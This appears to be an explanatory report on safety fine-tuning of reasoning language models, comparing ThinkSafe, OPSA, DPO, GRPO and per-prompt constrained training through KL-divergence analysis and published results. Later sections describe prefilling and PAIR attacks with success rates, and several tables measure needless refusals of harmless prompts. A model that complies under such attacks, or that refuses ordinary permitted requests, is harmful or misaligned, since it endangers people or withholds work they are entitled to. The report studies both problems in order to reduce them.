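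*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) comes closer to ThinkSafe because it trains on sampled responses. The model receives a task with a detailed prompt and writes its working and an answer. Fine-tuning then teaches the same model to give the answer directly from a shorter prompt. ThinkSafe keeps both the working and the answer, and adds the filter.

The instruction must also describe the prompt correctly. Someone has to decide in advance which prompts are harmful, and if a harmless one is listed as harmful, the reference model will probably refuse it and the refusal will pass a harm filter. The reasoning may also mention the instruction, for example by remarking that the user has labelled the request as harmful. The prompt used in training has no such label, but the remark contains nothing that Llama-Guard-3 should mark as unsafe.

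Lee and colleagues tried four wordings of the instruction to refuse on Qwen3-0.6B. Moving the instruction from before the prompt to after it made little difference to safety. Results were worse when the instruction asked the model to evaluate the prompt's risks and provide a reasoned refusal, or to examine the harmful intent and refuse. Reasoning performance was stable across all four wordings. The researchers suggest that the extra task weakens the instruction to refuse. They may be right, but they tested only the smallest model, which may have the most trouble with a two-part instruction.

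The filter then discarded these shares of the responses:

| Model | Harmful prompts, steered | Harmless prompts, unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.84% | 1.07% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.29% | 0.93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35% | 0.63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16% | 0.74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.86% | 11.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 2.93% | 2.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.48% | 0.81% |

Lee and colleagues give no shares for Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Within each family in the table, larger models lose fewer steered responses, which they take as a sign that the method may become more effective at scale. The shares show that one draw is usually enough. The column for harmless prompts also estimates the average of 1 − α, the limit given earlier on how far the native target can change a score between 0 and 1. That limit is about one percentage point for the Qwen3 models but 11 points for the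 smallest DeepSeek model, at least on the training prompts.

### How far steering moves the target

A low discard rate doesn't show that the accepted responses resemble draws from the native target. For example, if the instruction made a model give the same curt refusal every time, the filter would discard nothing.

To separate the two effects, let π(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to a harmful prompt when the instruction is present, and let α_π be the acceptance rate of these steered responses. The steered target is π+(y) = π(y) / α_π for accepted responses. The weight ratio

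w(y) = π(y) / p_ref(y)

is the factor by which steering multiplies the probability of an accepted response. Its mean under the native target is

m = Σ (p_ref(y) / α) × (π(y) / p_ref(y)) = α_π / α

where the sum runs over the accepted set S. So m is the factor by which steering raises the acceptance rate. The relative variance V is the variance of w under the native target, divided by m². Because w/m has a mean of 1, the mean of (w/m)² is 1 + V.

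Dividing the two targets gives π+(y) / p_ref+(y) = w(y) / m. The excess KL of the steered target, which by Lemma 4.1 is KL(π+ || p_ref+), is therefore the average of log(w/m) under π+. As the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the average of w/m under π+. Changing from an average under π+ to one under p_ref+ brings in another factor of w/m, so

KL(π+ || p_ref+) ≤ log( average of (w/m)² under p_ref+ ) = log(1 + V)

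Lee and colleagues use this bound in their Theorem 4.1. If steering multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, V is zero and the steered target equals the native target, however large m is.

Suppose the instruction changes the probabilities in the four-response example to 0.05 for full compliance, 0.05 for partial compliance, 0.81 for a reasoned refusal and 0.09 for a curt one. The acceptance rate rises from 0.10 to 0.90, so m = 9. But steering multiplies the reasoned refusal's original 0.06 by 13.5 and the curt refusal's 0.04 by only 2.25. Dividing these factors by the mean, m, gives 1.5 and 0.25, so 1 + V = 0.6 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 1.375 and V = 0.375. Reasoned refusals make up 90% of the steered target, compared with 60% of the native target. The steered target's excess KL is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25 = 0.226 nats, within the bound of log 1.375 = 0.318.

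The shift towards reasoned refusals may be welcome, but steering also makes safe partial answers much rarer if the filter accepts them. With the same steered probabilities, their share falls from 66.7% of the native target to 5.3% of the steered one, and the excess KL is 1.070 nats. An instruction to refuse favours refusals over other safe responses, and a harm filter such as Llama-Guard-3 does not correct this.

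Steering also limits the damage from filter errors by making unsafe candidates rare. If the filter wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe responses, they make up 31% of the native target but 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.55%, of the steered one. This assumes that the filter catches unsafe responses as well with steering as without it, which might not hold for responses that open with a refusal and then comply.

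This improvement looks like a defect when measured by excess KL. If the faulty filter passes each unsafe response with 5% probability, the excess KL is 0.568 nats, up from 0.226 with the perfect filter. Much of the increase comes from replacing unsafe responses that the native target would have kept. A small excess KL is therefore desirable only to the extent that the filter is reliable.

A developer who wants the native target could still use steering to find refusals faster. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) pairs a proposal distribution, which generates candidates, with rejection sampling, and relates both its speed and its accuracy to a single divergence. With the steered model as the proposal, the relation is

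KL(p_ref+ || π) = −log α_π + KL(p_ref+ || π+)

A small value on the left requires both a high acceptance rate and an accepted distribution close to the ideal one. In the example, the total is 0.417 nats, of which the rejections contribute 0.105 and the distortion 0.311. (The last figure differs from 0.226 because the divergence runs in the opposite direction.)

Another round of rejection can remove the distortion. If the developer keeps every curt refusal but only one in six reasoned ones, the retained probabilities are 0.09 and 0.135, which restores the ratio of 2 to 3. This takes 4.4 draws on average, compared with ten without steering. It would be much harder with real responses, because w is a product of ratios over hundreds or thousands of tokens and can vary enormously between responses. Lee and colleagues train on the filtered responses without reweighting them.

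### Comparison with an external teacher

The usual alternative to self-generated examples is to take them from another model, the teacher. Theorem 4.1 compares the two sources by how far their accepted distributions lie from the reference model. Let λ be the proportion of harmful prompts, and let G_b and G_h be the average excess KL of the teacher's target on harmless and harmful prompts. Let H be the average excess KL of the steered target on harmful prompts. The steered method has no excess KL on harmless prompts, because for those it draws from the reference model without an instruction.

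By Lemma 4.1, the average distances from the reference model are

teacher: C + (1 − λ)G_b + λG_h

ThinkSafe: C + λH

where C is the average of −log α over all prompts. Subtracting removes C, so the teacher's target is further away by exactly

(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH

Since H is at most the average of log(1 + V) over harmful prompts, the teacher's target is certainly further away if

(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h > λ × average of log(1 + V)

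Suppose half the prompts are harmful and each of those behaves like the four-response example. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.159, and the exact threshold, λH, is 0.113. A teacher with an excess KL of 0.3 on harmless prompts and 0.1 on harmful ones has a weighted total of 0.20, which meets the condition. If the excess is 0.12 on both kinds of prompt, the total is 0.12 and the condition fails, although the self-generated target is still slightly closer. If the excess is 0.1 on both, the teacher's target is closer.

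The condition is quite plausible for long responses. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a teacher that differs from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token is 20 nats away after 2,000 tokens. On harmless prompts this is only a disadvantage for the teacher, but on harmful prompts H also accumulates over tokens. Whether the condition holds for a particular pair of models has to be tested empirically, and nothing in the theorem makes it depend on their sizes.

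Lee and colleagues tested whether using a teacher of similar size would avoid a loss of reasoning ability. They used refusal steering to generate data from Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's data. The DeepSeek model's safety average, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own data. But both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, which would take its reasoning average from 64.9 to about 42, well below the 53.8 that its teacher scored before training. A second exchange, between Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B model, also produced some safety gains and lower reasoning scores.

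Larger teachers from the student's own family gave mixed results. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, data from the 8B model improved both reasoning and safety, but the student's own data improved reasoning more per unit of safety gained. For Qwen3-0.6B, the student's own data and data from larger teachers both improved safety but weakened reasoning somewhat.

Theorem 4.1 follows from the definitions, so these results do not test it and no experiment could refute it. Experiments could check whether its condition holds by estimating G_b, G_h and H, but the exchange instead measured safety and reasoning scores after training. Its results are consistent with the additional hypothesis that training on a more distant target damages reasoning more. However, the teacher's data also differed in content, length and style, any of which could have contributed to the damage.

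### Temperature and truncated sampling

Lemma 4.1 and Theorem 4.1 concern the model's own probabilities, but Lee and colleagues drew their examples from a modified version. They used a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to sum to one. This favors tokens that were already likely. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens with a total probability of at least 95%. For the Qwen3 models, they also kept at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step (top-k sampling).

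The following calculation is this report's own and treats each response in the example as a single token. At a temperature of 0.6, the odds between reasoned and curt refusals rise from 1.5 to 1.5^(1/0.6) = 1.966, so the native target of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.663 and 0.337, only 0.008 nats from the original. The acceptance rate changes much more, falling from 0.10 to 0.022, because compliance was already the most likely response.

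After the temperature adjustment, full and partial compliance together have a probability of 97.8%. If top-p truncation is applied next, a common order in sampling software, it removes both refusals and rejection sampling never finishes. Real models choose responses token by token, so a refusal has many chances to begin, but the sampler will never produce one if every opening that leads to a refusal is unlikely enough.

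With steering, the same settings have the opposite effect. The temperature raises the acceptance rate from 0.90 to 0.982 and the share of reasoned refusals in the steered target from 90% to 97.5%, so the excess KL grows from 0.226 to 0.404 nats. At this temperature, reasoned refusals make up 95.7% of all steered responses, so top-p truncation removes everything else. The filter then discards no responses, and the excess KL rises to 0.511 nats. Some of the low discard rates among the larger models may therefore reflect the sampling settings as well as how readily the models refuse when told to.

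Sharpening also affects harmless prompts, where Theorem 4.1 assumes that the self-generated excess KL is zero. This is exactly true only when the examples are sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. Defining the reference model to include its usual sampling settings would not solve the problem, because training fits the model's unmodified probabilities to the sharpened examples, and sampling from the trained model with the same settings sharpens those probabilities again. If training reproduced the proportions of 0.663 and 0.337 perfectly, sampling at temperature 0.6 would change them to 0.755 and 0.245.

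Drawing the examples at temperature 1 without truncation would fix the mismatch, but the examples would then contain more of the unlikely tokens that can lead a long chain of reasoning into error. A developer could compare the two settings on a small model with modest compute.

### Rewriting and retrying

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, start with safety examples from other sources. They ask the model they intend to train to restate each example's reasoning in its own words and, separately, to express its final answer naturally. They keep the original if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases that suggest the model is commenting on the rewriting task. This preserves every prompt, but leaves the training set with a mixture of the model's own wording and wording from other sources. Neither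 check is a safety classifier, so the procedure does not guarantee that rewrites stay inside the accepted set.

Rewriting mainly changes how a response is worded and leaves the choice of response to the external source. If that source always refuses curtly, the rewrites will probably be curt refusals in the model's own style. In the four-response example, such a target has an excess KL of at least 0.916 nats even if the wording matches the reference model perfectly. Refusal steering leaves the model some choice about how to refuse, although the steering instruction influences that choice.

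Xie and colleagues nevertheless recovered much of the lost reasoning ability. Their base model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of short, fixed refusals, reduced this to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version reduced it to 48.7%. Training raised the average rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original data and to 96.3% with the rewritten data. On STAR-1, whose examples contain more careful reasoning, rewriting gained only 3.4 points.

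In another experiment, Xie and colleagues held the number of training examples at 600 and varied the proportion that the model had rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewriting to 66.4% with all examples rewritten. This is better evidence than the teacher exchange that closeness to the model matters, because each rewrite keeps the substance of the original. But they measured closeness by how similar the trained and original models' answers to mathematics problems were, not by KL divergence, and rewriting may also have lengthened the very short refusals.

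They also found that very few examples can be enough to make a model refuse. Training on ten examples from each of three datasets raised the average rate of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. But the proportion of harmless XSTest prompts that the models did not refuse fell from 100% to between 30.2% and 51.8%. So although ordinary rejection sampling could supply ten examples even at low acceptance rates, training on so few did not teach the models when to refuse, and they were far from reproducing the native target across all prompts.

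López-Ávila and colleagues kept refusal steering and concentrated on the prompts where it fails. One steered draw from Qwen3-8B left 19.88% of their political prompts without an accepted refusal. In ThinkSafe, filtering removed only 0.16% of the same model's steered responses. The two studies used different prompts and different filters. López-Ávila and colleagues required WildGuard to classify the response as a refusal, whereas ThinkSafe required only that Llama-Guard-3 classify it as safe. Discarding the failures also changes the mix of prompts, though less severely than the five-draw baseline did. With one draw, a prompt survives with probability α_π, so the training set underrepresents prompts where the model is less likely to refuse when instructed to.

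Their main remedy, Escalate, retries the original instruction and then moves to a stronger one, which it can also repeat. This reduced the failures to 79 prompts, or 0.20%. The target therefore differs between prompts. Nearly all examples come from the usual steered target when the original instruction usually works, but most come from the stronger instruction when it usually fails. The stronger instruction may further distort the proportions among accepted responses. López-Ávila and colleagues do not report how many prompts each step recovered, so the size of this shift is unknown.

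Graft, a remedy that takes less compute, attaches a neutral refusal from one prompt to another prompt that has none. The model wrote the refusal for a different prompt, so it may be an unlikely response to the new one. Repeating stock refusals also reduces variety, and when López-Ávila and colleagues combined Graft with Escalate, they used each refusal at most five times. They do not claim that any of their strategies gave the best trained model overall.

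The source of the harmless examples had a clearer effect. With single-draw refusals, the model refused 15.2% of harmless XSTest prompts when trained on SafeChain's external answers and 5.2% when trained on its own answers. With grafted refusals, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. In both cases, using the model's own answers made unsafe responses slightly more common. The two sets of harmless examples had almost identical prompts, but WildGuard had checked only the model's own answers for refusals, so that check may explain part of the improvement.

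## Choosing the training loss

The simplest way to train on accepted responses is to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p_θ(y) over the training examples, where p_θ is the model in training. If the examples are draws from a target q, this average splits into two parts:

average of −log p_θ(y) under q = H(q) + KL(q || p_θ)

H(q) is the entropy of the target, the average of −log q(y), and training cannot change it. Minimising cross-entropy therefore minimises the forward KL, KL(q || p_θ). Its value on a given prompt is the fitting error δ, which measures how far the trained model remains from the target. In the four-response example, the native target has an entropy of 0.673 nats, and the reference model's cross-entropy on draws from it is 2.976 nats. The fitting error therefore starts at 2.976 − 0.673 = 2.303 nats, which is −log α, and would fall to zero if the model matched the target.

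Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works in the other direction. By the identity derived earlier for the reward objective, maximising it is the same as minimising KL(p_θ || r_β), where r_β is the reference model tilted towards high reward. This is a reverse KL, an average over the model's own responses. (The penalty, KL(p_θ || p_ref), is also a reverse KL, but it measures the distance to the reference model and is only one part of the objective.)

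The choice of KL direction matters when the model can only approximate its target. A model that could represent any distribution would reach its target under either loss, and the two targets nearly coincide when the reward is yes-or-no and β is small.

### An imperfect fit in each direction

Suppose the model in the four-response example has a defect. It can't tell reasoned refusals from partial compliance, perhaps because both discuss the dangerous subject at length, so it always gives them equal probability. The best it can do under each loss is as follows, with β = 0.1 for the reverse KL:

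| | Native target | Best fit, forward KL | Best fit, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Partial compliance | 0 | 0.300 | 0.018 |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.018 |
| Curt refusal | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.964 |
| Acceptance rate | 1 | 0.700 | 0.981 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes the model for making any of the target's responses rare, so the model keeps its reasoned refusals even though this brings 30% partial compliance. Reverse KL penalizes it for producing responses that the target almost never gives, so the model stops giving reasoned refusals and almost always responds curtly. The reverse fit is much safer, but it loses most of the variety that the native target was meant to preserve.

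Forward KL also sums only over accepted responses, so it ignores how the model distributes probability among rejected ones. Placing 30% on dangerous instructions gives the same loss as placing 30% on gibberish. Reverse KL to the native target is infinite for any model that gives a rejected response positive probability, as language models do. A developer who wants to use reverse KL needs a softer target, such as r_β with β above zero.

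Forward and reverse KL also differ in which prefixes (the text so far) they train on, and this matters more for long responses. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of token-by-token divergences, each averaged over prefixes drawn from the first distribution in the KL. Under forward KL, those prefixes come from the target. If the accepted responses are refusals, hardly any of them begin with "Sure, here is how", so the model gets little training in recovering from such a start. Under reverse KL, the prefixes come from the model itself, including its bad starts, but the model must keep generating new text throughout training.

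### Four ways to train Qwen3-0.6B

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two methods that learn from the model's own current responses. The first was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for each was the probability that Llama-Guard-3 gave to the verdict "safe", plus a reward for properly marked reasoning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the better responses more likely. Training also used a KL penalty of β = 0.04 and a limit on how far one update can go.

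The second, on-policy self-distillation, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. On harmful prompts, only the teacher sees the refusal instruction. The student generates a response, and the loss at each token is the reverse KL from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's. This method uses no filter, so the student's target on harmful prompts is the unfiltered steered distribution.

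They also tried a variant of ThinkSafe that keeps cross-entropy on the refusals but replaces it on harmless prompts with the forward KL from the reference model to the student. This KL is computed over the whole vocabulary at every token of a response that the reference model wrote.

| Method | Loss on harmful prompts | Loss on harmless prompts | Safety average (lower is safer) | Reasoning average | Hours |
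|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 48.22% | 44.95% | – |
| ThinkSafe | Cross-entropy on accepted steered responses | Cross-entropy on accepted ordinary responses | 29.65% | 43.97% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | Same as ThinkSafe | Token-wise forward KL to the reference model | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Token-wise reverse KL to the steered reference model | Token-wise reverse KL to the reference model | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
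| GRPO | Reward with a reverse KL penalty | Reward with a reverse KL penalty | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |

The hours are for two H100 GPUs, and the ThinkSafe figures include 0.45 hours of data generation.

GRPO's safety result was poor, so the run evidently stopped far short of its objective's optimum. At β = 0.04, a reward that is 1 higher for safe responses multiplies the odds of a safe response by exp(25), or about 72 billion, so the optimal policy would almost never be unsafe. One likely reason for the shortfall is that GRPO had to find refusals without the instruction. The share of groups of eight with no safe response is 43% if one response in ten is safe, and 92% if one in a hundred is. Llama-Guard's graded score still ranks the responses in such a group, but only by how obviously unsafe they are.

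The graded score also changes the optimum. Tilting by a yes-or-no reward preserves the odds between accepted responses, but tilting by a score multiplies the odds of a response rated 0.99 over one rated 0.80 by exp(0.19/0.04), about 116, even though a filter would accept both. (GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which changes its scale, so this factor is only a guide.) Even a run that reached the optimum would therefore have favoured the responses Llama-Guard scores highest, which could well be short stock refusals.

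On-policy self-distillation is a closer comparison, because it also uses the refusal instruction. It beat plain ThinkSafe by 0.75 points on safety and 1.7 on reasoning, but used twelve times as much compute. Lee and colleagues cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025) for the claim that online reinforcement learning retains prior knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning scores fit that claim. But the GRPO model also changed its behaviour on harmful prompts much less, and a model that changes less can more easily retain what it knew. None of the four runs trained on samples from the native target for harmful prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether aiming at the KL-optimal distribution helps.

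### What the extra KL term corrected

Adding the KL term to ThinkSafe improved safety by 3.25 points and reasoning by 1.5. The safety gain seems odd because the term applies only to harmless prompts, and fewer needless refusals can explain only part of it. The safety score averages four components, so a gain of 3.25 means 13 points in total. The rate of needless refusals on XSTest started at 6.4%, so it can account for at most 6.4 of those points. The other three tests must have improved by at least 2.2 points each on average, so changing the loss on harmless prompts made the model refuse more harmful ones.

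The KL term trains the model toward p_ref, the unfiltered reference model, while cross-entropy on accepted responses trains it toward p_ref+. These distributions are almost the same on harmless prompts. The filter discarded 1.07% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to those prompts, and if the rate were equal for every prompt, the two targets would be 0.011 nats apart. This difference can hardly explain the gain, and p_ref is also slightly less safe than p_ref+.

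The two losses also agree in expectation, since at a given prefix the average cross-entropy over next tokens drawn from the reference model equals the full-vocabulary KL plus a constant. But cross-entropy is noisier because it uses only the one token the reference model sampled, while the KL term uses the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. With one response per prompt, those probabilities add a lot of information. The less noisy signal on harmless prompts may have left the shared parameters freer to fit the refusals.

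Another possible explanation is the sampling temperature. Lee and colleagues drew the examples at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens their distribution, and cross-entropy trains the model to match that sharpened distribution. The KL term uses the reference model's whole next-token distribution, so it presumably restores the original proportions, although the prefixes still come from the sharpened sampler. The plain run may therefore have fitted the wrong target well, whereas the first explanation is that it fitted its target badly. Under either explanation, the plain run fell short of p_ref+ on harmless prompts by more than the choice of target can explain, but the shortfall in nats can't be calculated from the scores. Comparing the KL term with cross-entropy on the same examples, drawn at temperature 1, would distinguish the two explanations.

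### DPO and what a pairwise loss leaves open

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the closed-form optimum in a different way. It needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a dispreferred one y_l. In the earlier expression for the reward in terms of r_β, the awkward constant β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y_w with probability σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Putting the model in training where r_β stood gives the loss

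−log σ( β (δ_θ − δ_ref) )

where δ_θ is log p_θ(y_w) − log p_θ(y_l) and δ_ref is the same quantity for the reference model. (These pairwise gaps are not the fitting error.) The developer needs no reward model and generates nothing during training.

The native target can be the optimum of such a loss if the filter labels the pairs. It always labels an accepted response as preferred to a rejected one, and it picks between two accepted responses at random with equal probability. Pairs with one rejected response drive the odds of rejected responses towards zero. For pairs of accepted responses, the average loss is lowest at δ_θ = δ_ref, so the odds between them stay as they were. A real preference dataset that only pairs refusals with compliance has no pairs of accepted responses, so nothing in the loss preserves their proportions.

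Such a dataset also allows a more dangerous outcome, in which the loss falls while the model refuses less often. This can happen because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in a pair. In the four-response example, suppose the only training pair marks the reasoned refusal as preferred to full compliance, with β = 0.1. Suppose also that training changes the probability of full compliance from 0.70 to 0.01, the reasoned refusal from 0.06 to 0.03, the curt refusal from 0.04 to 0.01 and partial compliance from 0.20 to 0.95. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.531, but the model refuses 4% of the time instead of 10%.

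Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability during this kind of training. It would not happen if every response had its own independent parameter, because gradient descent would raise the preferred response's probability and lower the dispreferred one's. In a neural network the two responses share parameters, so an update can lower both probabilities as long as the dispreferred response's falls faster. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite work by Fisch and others in which the rewards implied by DPO drifted towards infinity and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability.

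One safeguard is to add cross-entropy on the preferred response. With equal weights, the combined loss in the example rises from 3.51 to 4.04, so the displaced model no longer looks like an improvement. Developers can also include pairs in which partial compliance is the dispreferred response, but they can't list every bad answer that might gain the displaced probability.

Yang and colleagues' own argument concerns the reference model. At the optimum of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the gap between the two responses is δ_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model makes the worse response sufficiently more likely than the better one, this sum is negative and the worse response is still more likely at the optimum. This happens in the β = 0.5 column of the earlier table. The reference model's log-probability for full compliance is 2.457 nats higher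 than for a reasoned refusal, so a reward difference of 1 makes the refusal more likely only if β is below 0.407.

They conclude from this that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if the RLHF optimum prefers the right response in every pair. That seems too strong, because DPO's derivation doesn't use the sign of the gap. With unlimited data whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, whether or not that optimum is good. The condition is better read as a test of whether the shared optimum is desirable. On real datasets, which are finite and usually have one label per pair, the two objectives do differ, because DPO can keep widening the gap as long as training continues.

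They also warn that DPO's gradient weakens as δ_θ rises above δ_ref, so training may stall while the model still prefers the worse response. How much this matters depends on how strongly the reference model prefers that response. In the example, the factor σ(−β(δ_θ − δ_ref)) that scales the gradient falls only from 0.5 to 0.44 by the time the model is indifferent between the two. But whole responses can differ by much more than 2.457 nats. If the reference model favours a long compliant answer by 100 nats, the factor at the point of indifference is 0.00005. Yang and colleagues propose constraining DPO's target margin to be non-negative, so that a model can't satisfy the loss while still preferring the worse response. In safety training, DPO is therefore least dependable on the prompts where the reference model complies most readily.

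### OPSA: learning from the model's own text

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that ThinkSafe fixed only half of the problem, because its examples come from the right model but the model learns them as fixed text rather than as corrections to what it would itself have written. Their method, OPSA, is a form of on-policy self-distillation with two changes from Lee and colleagues' version. The teacher also gets an instruction on harmless prompts, to answer directly and not refuse, and the instruction for harmful prompts is found by a search.

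The search uses the teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful prompts on which an instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and three of them, with flip rates from 9% to 78%, were used for training. In each of three models, the higher the instruction's flip rate, the fewer harmful responses the model gave after training.

The winning instruction forbids a safer or educational version of the content and ends "Respond with a brief, clear refusal only." It produces refusals efficiently but is a poor way to approach the native target. A high flip rate, like a low discard rate, doesn't measure the proportions among accepted responses. OPSA also gives the teacher an instruction on harmless prompts, so its target there isn't p_ref+ either.

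Fu and colleagues nevertheless got better results than with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe. Both used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, where Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added ones. Harmful responses are the average over three tests, over-refusal over two, and reasoning over three mathematics and science tests and two coding tests, all in per cent:

| Model | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, OPSA | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, OPSA | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
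|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA reasons better than ThinkSafe in all five rows. It also does better on safety, except that it gives slightly more harmful responses on Qwen3-8B and far more needless refusals on Qwen3-1.7B. If a small KL divergence from the native target were what protects reasoning, OPSA's blunt instruction ought to have made it reason worse than ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues didn't measure that divergence, so the results only suggest that the training procedure matters at least as much as the choice of target.

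Their explanation is that the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses. They took 500 responses by the original Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts and measured, token by token, how far each model diverged from the instructed teacher. For the untrained model, the divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and was highest on words such as "Sure" and "Certainly". The ThinkSafe model stayed further from the teacher than the OPSA model. The comparison slightly favors OPSA, because the teacher used OPSA's instruction, while ThinkSafe, if they reproduced it faithfully, had learned from a milder one.

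Attacks are a cleaner test of the explanation. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. A model trained on refusals seldom sees such prefixes. OPSA cut the attack's success rate from 14.3% to 3.6% on R1-Distill-1.5B, from 8.2% to 0.4% on R1-Distill-8B, and to zero on the two larger Qwen3 models. Against PAIR, where an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's answers, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on two models and worse on three.

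Fu and colleagues also tested the direction of the KL divergence on Qwen3-0.6B. The student generated the prefixes in every case, and only the divergence at each token changed. The main results above use the equal mixture.

| Divergence at each token | Harmful | Over-refusal | Composite safety score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 11.8% | 10.3% | 88.80 |
| Reverse | 13.6% | 8.5% | 88.48 |
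| Equal mixture | 15.4% | 6.4% | 88.18 |

They prefer the mixture because it refuses fewer harmless requests. A blend of two losses should normally score between them, but this one falls outside their range on both measures. With only one run of each loss, that looks more like chance, or like three points on the usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal, than an effect of KL direction. All three scores are well above the 82.69 of the reproduced ThinkSafe model. That gain could come from the student's own prefixes, the full next-token distributions or the stronger instruction, but not from the choice between forward and reverse KL.

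### A constraint on every prompt

All the losses so far are averages over prompts, so they can be low even if the model still complies with a few harmful prompts. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, minimise the reverse KL from the trained model to a helpful but unsafe reference model, averaged over harmless prompts. They constrain each prompt separately, requiring the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless prompt.

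The training method weights each example's constraint with its own multiplier. After every few gradient steps on the weighted loss, it raises the multipliers for examples that still violate their constraints and lowers them for examples that satisfy theirs by a margin. Training therefore puts increasing weight on the prompts whose constraints are hardest to satisfy. A constraint on the average over prompts would use one multiplier for all of them, and a fixed penalty uses one weight chosen in advance.

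Giving each prompt its own multiplier addresses a weakness of the reward objective, where a single β makes some prompts much safer than others. To raise acceptance to 99%, a prompt with an initial acceptance rate of 0.1 needs β = 0.147, while one with a rate of 0.0001 needs β = 0.072. With separate multipliers, training can adjust how strongly it pushes each prompt toward acceptable outputs.

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with baselines including SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues' preference method. They measured KL divergence on held-out harmless prompts and used a separate classifier to judge whether responses to a second set of safety prompts were harmless. The settings below are some of those they ran.

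| Method | KL to the reference, harmless prompts | Responses judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO, milder setting | 1.4 | 45% |
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average constraint, looser | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average constraint, tighter | 5 | 78% |
| Constraint on every example | 0.2 | 96% |

Much of the difference comes from the hard prompts. Over the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with a constraint on every example and about 0.3 with either alternative. The model trained with a constraint on every example refused every held-out harmful prompt from one dataset. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods at the same refusal rate.

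Like the problem that Lemma 4.1 solves, the design has closeness to the reference model as its objective and safety as a hard condition, but its optimum is not the native target because the KL divergence covers only harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the condition requires only enough probability on a refusal. A model that always gives a curt refusal to these prompts therefore satisfies the condition and is not penalized for losing its other safe responses.

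Constraining every example also makes training sensitive to each labelling mistake. If a harmless prompt were wrongly listed as harmful, its multiplier would keep growing until the model refused the prompt. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the model violate each constraint for a penalty. With a small penalty, the divergence on harmless prompts fell to 0.087 and the share of harmless responses fell to 60%, so on their data the relaxation also allowed many violations that were not due to labelling mistakes.

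It is unclear from these results whether OPSA or the constrained method works better, because the models, tests and baselines differ, and Hounie and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning. OPSA changes which points within a response receive training, while the constrained method's multipliers change which prompts do. A developer could use both by applying a multiplier for each prompt to OPSA's token-wise loss.

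## Why the trained model can miss the target

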